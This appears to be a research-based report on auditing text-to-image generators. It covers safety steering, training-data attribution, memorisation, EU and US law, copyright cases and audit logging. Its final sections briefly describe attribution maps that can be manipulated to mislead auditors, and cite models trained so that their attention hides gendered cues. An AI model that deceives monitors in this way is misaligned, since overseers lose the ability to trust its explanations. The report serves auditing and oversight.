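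A feature that detects a concept may not control it. Xu and colleagues tried to suppress ten art styles, but not nudity, by reversing the feature that matched each style. According to a style classifier, this removed the style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images, compared with 3.5% when they reversed a feature for a different style. Results varied widely by style: mosaic disappeared from all 40 test images, and neon from only one.

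Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, used sparse features to suppress unsafe content in two larger models. Their method, SafeDIG, selects where in the network to intervene, then moves the internal vectors either towards safe examples or away from harmful features. They generated ten images for each I2P prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. SAeUron in the table is an earlier method based on sparse features.

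| Method | Unsafe images, FLUX.1 [dev] | Prompts with any unsafe image, FLUX.1 [dev] | Unsafe images, SD 3.5 Large | Prompts with any unsafe image, SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 54.0% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG halved the share of unsafe images in FLUX.1 [dev], but more than a third of the prompts still gave at least one unsafe image in ten tries. These remaining failures cluster on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 11.5% chance of giving an unsafe image on each try, about 71% of prompts would have given at least one. It therefore makes sense to rerun a prompt with many seeds after a complaint. SAeUron produced fewer unsafe images than the unprotected model, but from more prompts, so an audit should report both the share of images that are unsafe and the share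 of prompts that give at least one.

The effect on image quality depended on where the intervention took place. Xue and colleagues measured it with FID, which, like KID, is lower when two sets of images are more alike. FID was 1.4 for changes to the text encoder, 6.4 for the middle of the network and 11.9 for the later layers. These figures come from simpler versions of the method, which left more unsafe images than the full version (18.9% for the middle layers), so they do not measure how the full version affects image quality.

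*What Concepts Lie Within?* comes closest to giving each word a safety score. It records how strongly every attention head responds to a prompt token and compares that pattern with the patterns of known risky and safe concepts. It then weakens attention to the risky tokens. This reduced its measure of sexual content from 100% to 45.9% in FLUX and to 38.0% in Qwen-Image. After the intervention, the rates for other harms in FLUX ranged from 22.7% for drug use to 52.3% for horror. *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* instead learns concept vectors and adds them to the attention heads without changing the model's parameters. It reports that the vectors have a nearly linear effect in SD 3.5, PixArt and FLUX, so a developer can adjust the strength of a concept gradually.

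### Why the prompt cannot settle a copying complaint

Suppose a prompt contains an artist's name and the artist recognises their style in the picture. If deleting the name changes every picture the prompt produces, the name has a strong influence. But the model may have learned the artist's brushwork and colours from hundreds of paintings without reproducing any of them.

Copying can also happen when the prompt contains no name. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes memorisation as generating near-identical copies of a training image from its caption, even with different seeds. That caption might be an ordinary product description.

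Word maps are especially unreliable here. Earlier studies found "trigger" words that strongly drive copying, and changing such a word can alter the output. Kim and No point out that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder moves most of a trigger word's influence into the end token and its copies in the padding. A heat map of the word's own vector could therefore miss an effect that deleting the word from the prompt could reveal. When they replaced the padding with exclamation marks and masked the end token, the copying largely stopped and different seeds again gave different pictures.

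Attention patterns can still suggest copying. Kim and No cite earlier work in which memorised prompts drew unusually high attention to the end token in the last denoising steps. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) examines attention for both verbatim copies and templates, where the model repeats a fixed design with variations. *Broken Memories* (2026) aims to detect memorised pictures while the model is generating them. A reviewer can use these signals to flag a possible copy, but finding the original requires a search of the training images.

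### Finding influential images by unlearning

A training image influenced a picture if the model would be less able to produce that picture without having trained on the image. The direct test is to remove the image, retrain the model and compare the results, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for every training image.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, build on an earlier method from the same group that reverses the test. It makes the model forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the model has forgotten along with it:

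1. Take the trained parameters θ₀ and the generated picture with its prompt, written ẑ.
2. Change the parameters in the direction that raises the model's loss on ẑ: θ′ = θ₀ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ₀).
3. For every training image z, compute the score τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ₀).

L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient, N is the number of training images and α is the step size. The matrix F estimates how much the rest of the model's knowledge depends on each parameter, and multiplying by its inverse limits the damage to that knowledge. If the loss rises from 0.100 to 0.112 on one training photograph and from 0.100 to 0.101 on another, their scores are 0.012 and 0.001, so the first photograph probably contributed more to the picture.

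The third step requires running the changed model on every training image. With about 100,000 images, this took 2.28 hours for one generated picture, which had taken 21.5 seconds to make.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the slow method's rankings. They generated 5,000 pictures and, for each one, used the slow method to rank the 10,000 most similar-looking training images by influence. The network learned to convert ordinary image and text features into new vectors, so that highly influential training images end up close to the generated picture. The system stores one vector for each training image and attributes a generated picture by finding the vectors nearest to its own.

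To test the rankings, they removed the top-ranked training images for each of 110 generated pictures, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much the model's loss on that picture rose. A larger increase means the method found more influential images.

| Method | Time per picture | Loss increase, 500 images removed (× 1,000) | Loss increase, 4,000 images removed (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
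| Random images | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Ordinary image and text similarity | 0.019 s | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| Learned search | 0.019 s | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning | 2.28 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |

The learned search was more than 400,000 times faster than unlearning. With 4,000 images removed, it achieved 81% of unlearning's improvement over random removal, while ordinary similarity achieved 63%. Similar images are therefore often influential, but not always. Removing 4,000 images, about 4% of that training set, had a much larger effect than removing 500, which shows that influence can be spread across many images.

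The evidence for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weaker because retraining it repeatedly would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues could check only whether the fast search agreed with the slow method on 100,000 preselected candidates per picture. In that model, the slow method's scores tracked caption similarity more than image similarity, and the fast search reproduces any errors this causes. The fast search also returns only a ranking, so the top image could account for a large part of the picture or almost none of it.

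*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) develops the unlearning approach further, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses distillation to make attribution faster.

### Tracing one concept to its sources

An artist's complaint may concern only the style of a picture, while a ranking for the whole picture mixes style with subject. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, published a method in October 2026, called CADT, that ranks training images for one concept at a time. It runs the denoiser twice on the same noisy image, once with the concept in the condition and once with a substitute, and subtracts the internal activations:

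R = H(x, t, target) − H(x, t, reference)

Here x is the noisy image and t is the denoising step. For a watercolour of a dog, the target might be "watercolour dog" and the reference "oil painting of a dog". CADT records how strong R is and how its direction changes over the denoising steps. It does the same for every training image, then ranks the training images by how closely their records match the picture's. It gives less weight to patterns that most training images share.

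In a small test, the researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked for a red triangle. The shape had to come from the blue triangles and the colour from the red circles. When CADT traced shape, 92% of its top ten images had the right shape, and when it traced colour, 94% had the right colour. D-TRAK, which gives one ranking for the whole picture, found the right colour almost every time but the right shape only 1% of the time. In a harder test with paintings in five styles, 89% of CADT's top ten matched the style and 15% matched the object. The best results from four older methods were 21% for style and 3% for object.

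These scores measure how many retrieved images share the concept. They do not show that removing those images would weaken the concept. An ordinary style classifier could also retrieve paintings in the right style. Zhang and colleagues list stronger causal tests as future work. For now, CADT is better suited to choosing which images to test by unlearning than to deciding how much any artist contributed.

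*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) ranks training images without access to the model. It scores them by how similar their features are to those of the generated image, favouring distinctive images over common ones. It then raises the score of images linked to the generated image in a knowledge graph, a database of connections such as who taught or influenced whom. In a test based on retraining with different subsets of the data, this method beat ordinary similarity and closed much of the gap to gradient methods. But a link between two painters can make a result more convincing to an art historian even if the model never learned from that link, so a reviewer should see the score with and without the graph.

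### Influence, similarity and memorisation

A copying review needs to keep four findings apart:

| Finding | How to test it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a name in the prompt | Delete the name and regenerate with many seeds | The name changes the picture |
| Similarity | Search for the closest training image | The picture resembles that image, for whatever reason |
| Influence of training images | Unlearn the picture, or retrain without the images | The model depended on those images to produce the picture |
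| Memorisation | Generate from the image's caption with many seeds | The model can reproduce that image |

Resemblance, influence and memorisation can each occur without the others. A generated photograph of the Eiffel Tower will closely resemble some training photograph, although thousands of others may have contributed just as much. A painting in the training set can influence the texture of a picture that looks nothing like it. A memorised image can also seem to have no influence. If the training set contains 50 copies of a poster, removing one changes almost nothing because 49 remain. Unlearning the generated poster should raise the loss on all 50, so it is the better test when duplicates are likely.

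Tests for memorisation can be too strict for a complaint about one picture. Kim and No started with a published list of 500 suspect prompts, of which only 86 were labelled as producing near-identical copies across seeds. To add more, they required each new prompt to reproduce a single training image with all ten seeds, with a score of at least 0.5 from a copy-detection network. This gives researchers a reliable set of examples, but an artist can have a valid complaint about a copy that appears with only one seed in a thousand. The reviewer should compare the disputed picture with the suspected original, both whole and in parts, because a copied figure on a new background may score low when the whole picture is compared.

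An outsider can make that comparison and repeat the prompt, even with a closed model. Confirming that the original was in the training data requires access to that data, and applying unlearning also requires the model's parameters. Even then, the result describes how the model made the picture, not whether the picture infringes copyright, which is a separate legal question.

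## What the law asks for and what an audit record can show

The main EU and US laws on AI-generated images cover whether an image carries a mark, whether safeguards work, what data a developer used for training and whether a picture copies a protected work. Word-level attribution, which shows which prompt word produced which part of a picture, can help with a few of these questions, but the laws don't require providers to supply it.

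| Rule or claim | What someone has to show | Word-level attribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Software can detect that the image is synthetic | Irrelevant |
| EU deepfake label | The image could pass as real, and viewers could see a label | Irrelevant, though the prompt may help |
| California AI Transparency Act | The image carries a hidden disclosure, and users have a detection tool | Irrelevant |
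| EU ban on intimate-image generators | The system's purpose, or what it can produce and how well its safeguards work | Useful for finding gaps in filters |
| US Take It Down Act | Publication without consent, or a platform's failure to remove the image | Irrelevant, though the prompt may help |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Irrelevant |
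| EU right to explanation | The AI system's role in a decision about a person | Rarely useful |
| Copyright claims | Copying during training, in the model or in its outputs | Sometimes useful for outputs |

### Marking images as synthetic

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to give generated images a machine-readable mark. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026, so they must now comply too. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

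Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, have a separate duty to label deepfakes. An image is a deepfake if it closely resembles a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic. This depends on context, so a generated background in a feature film is unlikely to count. Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Act does not apply to someone who posts a deepfake for purely personal reasons.

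A prompt that names a politician can help show that a resemblance was deliberate. But the legal test is how the finished image appears to its audience, and a word map doesn't help determine that.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It later assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

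According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient. One layer is metadata attached to the image file and digitally signed so that tampering can be detected. Another is an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that only C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's history, fits the code's description of the metadata. Providers may also keep a log or a database of image fingerprints, but the code doesn't require either.

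California's 2024 AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. They must also embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the creation time and a unique identifier. In 2025, the state postponed the law's start from January to August 2026.

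All of these marks record provenance, or where an image came from, but don't explain why it looks as it does. A picture of a red umbrella on a beach gets the same mark whether the word "red" changed only the canopy or the whole beach. To show that marking works, a provider has to test how often a detector finds the mark, including after ordinary edits such as cropping and compression.

An investigator could still use marks to find an explanation, because a unique identifier can point to a record that the provider keeps. The prompt should stay out of the image file. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code recommends additional metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data.

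### Intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers a provider if the system is intended to make such images. It also covers a provider that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

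The regulation's introductory text mentions cleaning the training data, teaching models to refuse requests, filtering content and detecting abuse as possible safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, and providers must respond when people find ways around them. A provider therefore needs test results, logs of filter decisions and a record of how it handled reports of misuse.

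Under the law, it matters whether an outcome is reproducible, so a provider should run each test prompt with many seeds. The regulation sets no acceptable rate, so the provider should report both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image. These two shares differed widely in Xue and colleagues' tests of SafeDIG.

Word-level attribution can show which term a prompt filter missed, but not that the safeguards as a whole are adequate. Testing also carries legal risks. The ban on systems that generate child abuse material allows red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat safeguards, only where national law provides a defence. An auditor has to establish whether one applies before generating or storing anything.

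The US Take It Down Act of 2025 regulates publication rather than image generators. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, subject to further conditions. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The important evidence is who appears in the image, whether they consented, who published it and when the platform acted. A prompt containing the victim's name could help show what the user intended, but a heat map for that name would add nothing to that evidence.

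### Documentation and explanation

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines include text-to-image models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what their providers must do:

- keep technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation for the authorities
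- give information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs by rights holders
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

Open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that the official template for the summary is mandatory, while the code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary.

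The summary describes the training data as a whole. A photographer might learn from it that a developer used a collection containing their work, but not whether any of their photographs influenced a particular generated image. The Act doesn't require providers to estimate that influence.

The Act also gives people a limited right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

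The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from one category. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. The high-risk rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

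A company that generates a picture for an advertisement makes no decision about anyone, so a viewer who dislikes the picture has no right to an explanation under this article. The right might apply if an employer used generated images in a system for assessing job applicants. A rejected applicant would mainly need to know how the employer used the images and how much they counted. Scores that credit image regions to prompt words would matter only if the prompt's wording had affected the assessment.

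### Copyright cases

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) describes the ruling as the UK's first court decision on generative AI and copyright.

The ruling did not settle whether training on copyrighted images is lawful. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It also dropped its claims about copying in the outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in.

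The judge accepted that a model could legally be an "article" even though it is intangible. But she found that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy, because its weights contain patterns learned from the photographs but do not store the photographs, as the law firm Simkins explains in *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). Getty won a smaller point on trade marks because, according to Ward Hadaway, another law firm, a few outputs from early versions of the model had features that resembled Getty's watermarks.

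Each part of the case called for different evidence. Records of where the developer's computers ran could have helped decide the training claim. Memorisation tests are relevant to whether a model contains copies, since a model that reproduces a photograph with many different seeds has kept more than general patterns. The trade mark claim depended on the generated pictures, so a log of the prompt and model version behind each one would have been useful. If the prompt had not included "Getty", a word map would have had no word to credit for the watermark.

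Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy, and the judge said the point could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark finding, according to Mondaq. Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the 2026 Court of Appeal hearing.

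In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court took a different view, holding that OpenAI's language models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The same reasoning could apply to an image generator that had memorised a photograph.

In the United States, plaintiffs have challenged both the training and the outputs of image generators. In August 2024, a federal judge let a group of artists proceed with copyright claims in Andersen v. Stability AI. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and their complaint showed the service's pictures of their characters beside the originals. In another suit, the photography company Evox Productions alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 copyrighted car photos for training, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

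Evox's claim depends on the training data, so word-level attribution is irrelevant to it. Attribution could help in a dispute over outputs, where a provider might argue that the user asked for the copy by naming a character. An expert could test that argument by deleting the name from the prompt and generating again with many seeds. If the character still appeared, the name would not have been necessary. A heat map that highlighted the character's face would not show whether the name was necessary.

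### What to record

A good log of how the service made the picture would make many of these disputes easier to resolve. The table shows such a log for the umbrella prompt, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt as typed | a red umbrella on a beach |
| Prompt as rewritten | a bright red umbrella on a sunny beach with white sand |
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5, with checksums of all its parts |
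| Seed | 4182 |
| Sampler | DDIM, 50 steps |
| Guidance scale | 7.5 (w = 6.5) |
| Prompt filter | version 3, score 0.02, limit 0.50, passed |
| Image filter | version 5, score 0.01, limit 0.40, passed |
| Picture | checksum, and the identifier embedded in the file |
| Attribution method | DAAM over all layers, heads and steps, with special tokens kept |
| Highest average weight for "red" | 0.02 |
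| Test of the attribution, 50 seeds | average LPIPS of 0.31 after deleting "red" and 0.12 after a harmless edit |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. It identifies a model more reliably than the model's name, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. An auditor can use the picture's checksum to confirm that a repeated run produced exactly the same image.

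The filter entries include scores and limits because, with a limit of 0.50, a score of 0.49 is a much narrower pass than a score of 0.02. The service should also log requests it refused. If it keeps records only for finished pictures, an auditor cannot tell how many harmless requests the filters blocked.

The record should show the test result next to the map to help readers judge how much to trust the map. In this invented case, deleting "red" changes the picture more than a harmless edit does, so the word has an effect. The record should also say that the test doesn't show whether the map puts that effect in the right place.

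DreamReader, the research toolkit from Prakash and colleagues, is a useful model for recording run settings. It records the model, the seed, the version of any dataset, and how researchers split that dataset into training and test examples. The dataset details matter for attribution methods that need their own training, such as sparse autoencoders. In a configuration file, users specify the exact layer, head and step of each measurement or edit, along with the device and numerical precision. Rounding differs between types of hardware, so the same seed can give slightly different pictures on two machines. An image service would also need to record prompt rewriting and filter decisions, which the toolkit does not list.

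The name of an attribution method isn't enough to repeat its calculation. Sarpong and Commey, who survey methods for predictive models, identify five choices that can determine the result:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- which reference the method compares the input with
- which path it follows between the two
- which altered inputs it samples
- which quantity it conserves as it passes credit back through the network

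Each method uses only some of these. For a deletion test on a prompt, the record should specify whether the tester removed the word or replaced it, and with what. For integrated gradients, it should include the baseline and the number of path points. A concept map also needs its full list of concepts.

### How much to store

Saving every attention weight takes a lot of space. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a cross-attention layer at the highest resolution has 77 tokens, 64 by 64 patches and 8 heads. Over 50 steps, at two bytes per weight, it produces

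77 × 4,096 × 8 × 50 × 2 = 252,313,600 bytes

or about 252 MB. The table shows how much space averaging would save for this one layer.

| What the service keeps | Size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, head and step | 252 MB | Nothing from this layer |
| Every token and step, heads averaged | 31.5 MB | Differences between heads |
| Every token and head, steps averaged | 5.0 MB | Changes during generation |
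| One summed map per token | 0.6 MB | Both |

The summed maps are 400 times smaller, but nobody can recover the separate weights from them. A reviewer could no longer see that some heads had responded to a live mouse and others to a computer mouse. They also couldn't tell whether "pouch" had started strongly and faded or had been weak throughout. The service should also store the maps unscaled, so that weak words still look weak.

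The whole model has 16 cross-attention layers at four resolutions. Saving all their attention weights would take about 1.66 GB per picture, or 1,660 TB a day for a service that makes a million pictures a day. Joint attention needs even more space. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, one head's full table at a single step has 4,429 × 4,429 weights and takes 39 MB.

It is usually better to save the settings, which take up a few kilobytes, and recompute the attention weights if somebody complains. This loses nothing if the run can be repeated exactly. The provider would have to keep the old model, but the roughly 1.1 billion parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.5, at two bytes each, take up just over 2 GB, about as much as the full attention weights for one or two pictures.

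The plan fails if the provider deletes the model or the software needed to run it. For example, Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from its cloud service in March 2026, so customers can no longer repeat their runs there. A provider that retires a model should keep a working copy for as long as people can bring complaints about its pictures. It could also save summed maps for every picture and full weights for a small random sample to check later recalculations.

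### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed record can itself cause harm. Prompts may contain names, medical details or sexual content, and EU data protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data. Anyone with the model, prompt, seed and other settings can generate the same picture again, so deleting the picture isn't enough to protect the person in it. Saved attention maps can also reveal a person's outline. When a provider has to erase a picture, it should also erase or separate the parts of the record that would let someone recreate the picture.

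Replacing the prompt with a checksum offers little protection. Someone who suspects that a user typed a particular name can calculate the checksums of likely prompts and look for a match. Encryption is safer if the provider restricts who has the key and logs each use of it.

Bias audits raise a further problem when they use sensitive data about real people, such as their ethnicity or health. A provision of the Digital Omnibus allows, but does not oblige, providers and deployers to process such data exceptionally, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, if not before, and may not give other parties access to it. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to see the data behind a provider's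 figures.

Providers also have legitimate reasons to keep parts of the record secret. Publishing the exact limits of a safety filter would help people evade it, and the instructions for rewriting prompts may be commercially valuable. But secrecy can make an independent audit impossible, as Urman and colleagues found when xAI withdrew access to its rewritten prompts.

One solution is to keep two versions of the record. The user would get their own prompt, the rewritten prompt, the model version and the reason for any refusal. An authority or an auditor bound by confidentiality would get the rest. The AI Act already takes this approach to documenting general-purpose models, since authorities that receive trade secrets under Article 53 must keep them confidential.

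### Methods that flatter the provider

A provider that chooses its own attribution method can choose the one that makes its model look best. For example, a company that used BiasMap could truthfully report that its gender and profession maps overlapped less, without mentioning that most of the gender gap in the pictures remained. It could also make a concept's map fainter by adding a near-synonym to the list of concepts.

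Trying many methods also makes a favourable result more likely by chance. Suppose each of five methods has a 20% chance of missing a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the provider reports only that method's result, an outsider cannot tell whether the other methods found the problem.

People can also manipulate attribution maps deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which researchers made a model's maps show almost anything while barely changing its predictions. Similarly, Pruthi and colleagues trained text classifiers whose attention hid their use of gendered words. A digital signature on the audit record would show that nobody had altered the map since the provider signed it, but not whether the map was misleading from the start.

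The best protection is to fix the method, settings and test prompts before anyone sees the results, and to publish the results of every method tried. The auditor, not the provider, should choose the prompts and seeds and repeat some of the runs independently. Where possible, the auditor should also check the main findings by changing the prompt and counting what appears in the pictures, since a provider cannot improve those counts by redrawing a heat map.

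Under EU law, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, can request information from providers, who risk a fine if they supply incorrect or misleading information. The regulation doesn't mention heat maps, but a provider that submitted one as proof of what caused a picture, knowing that the map had failed a deletion test, could struggle to argue that it wasn't misleading.
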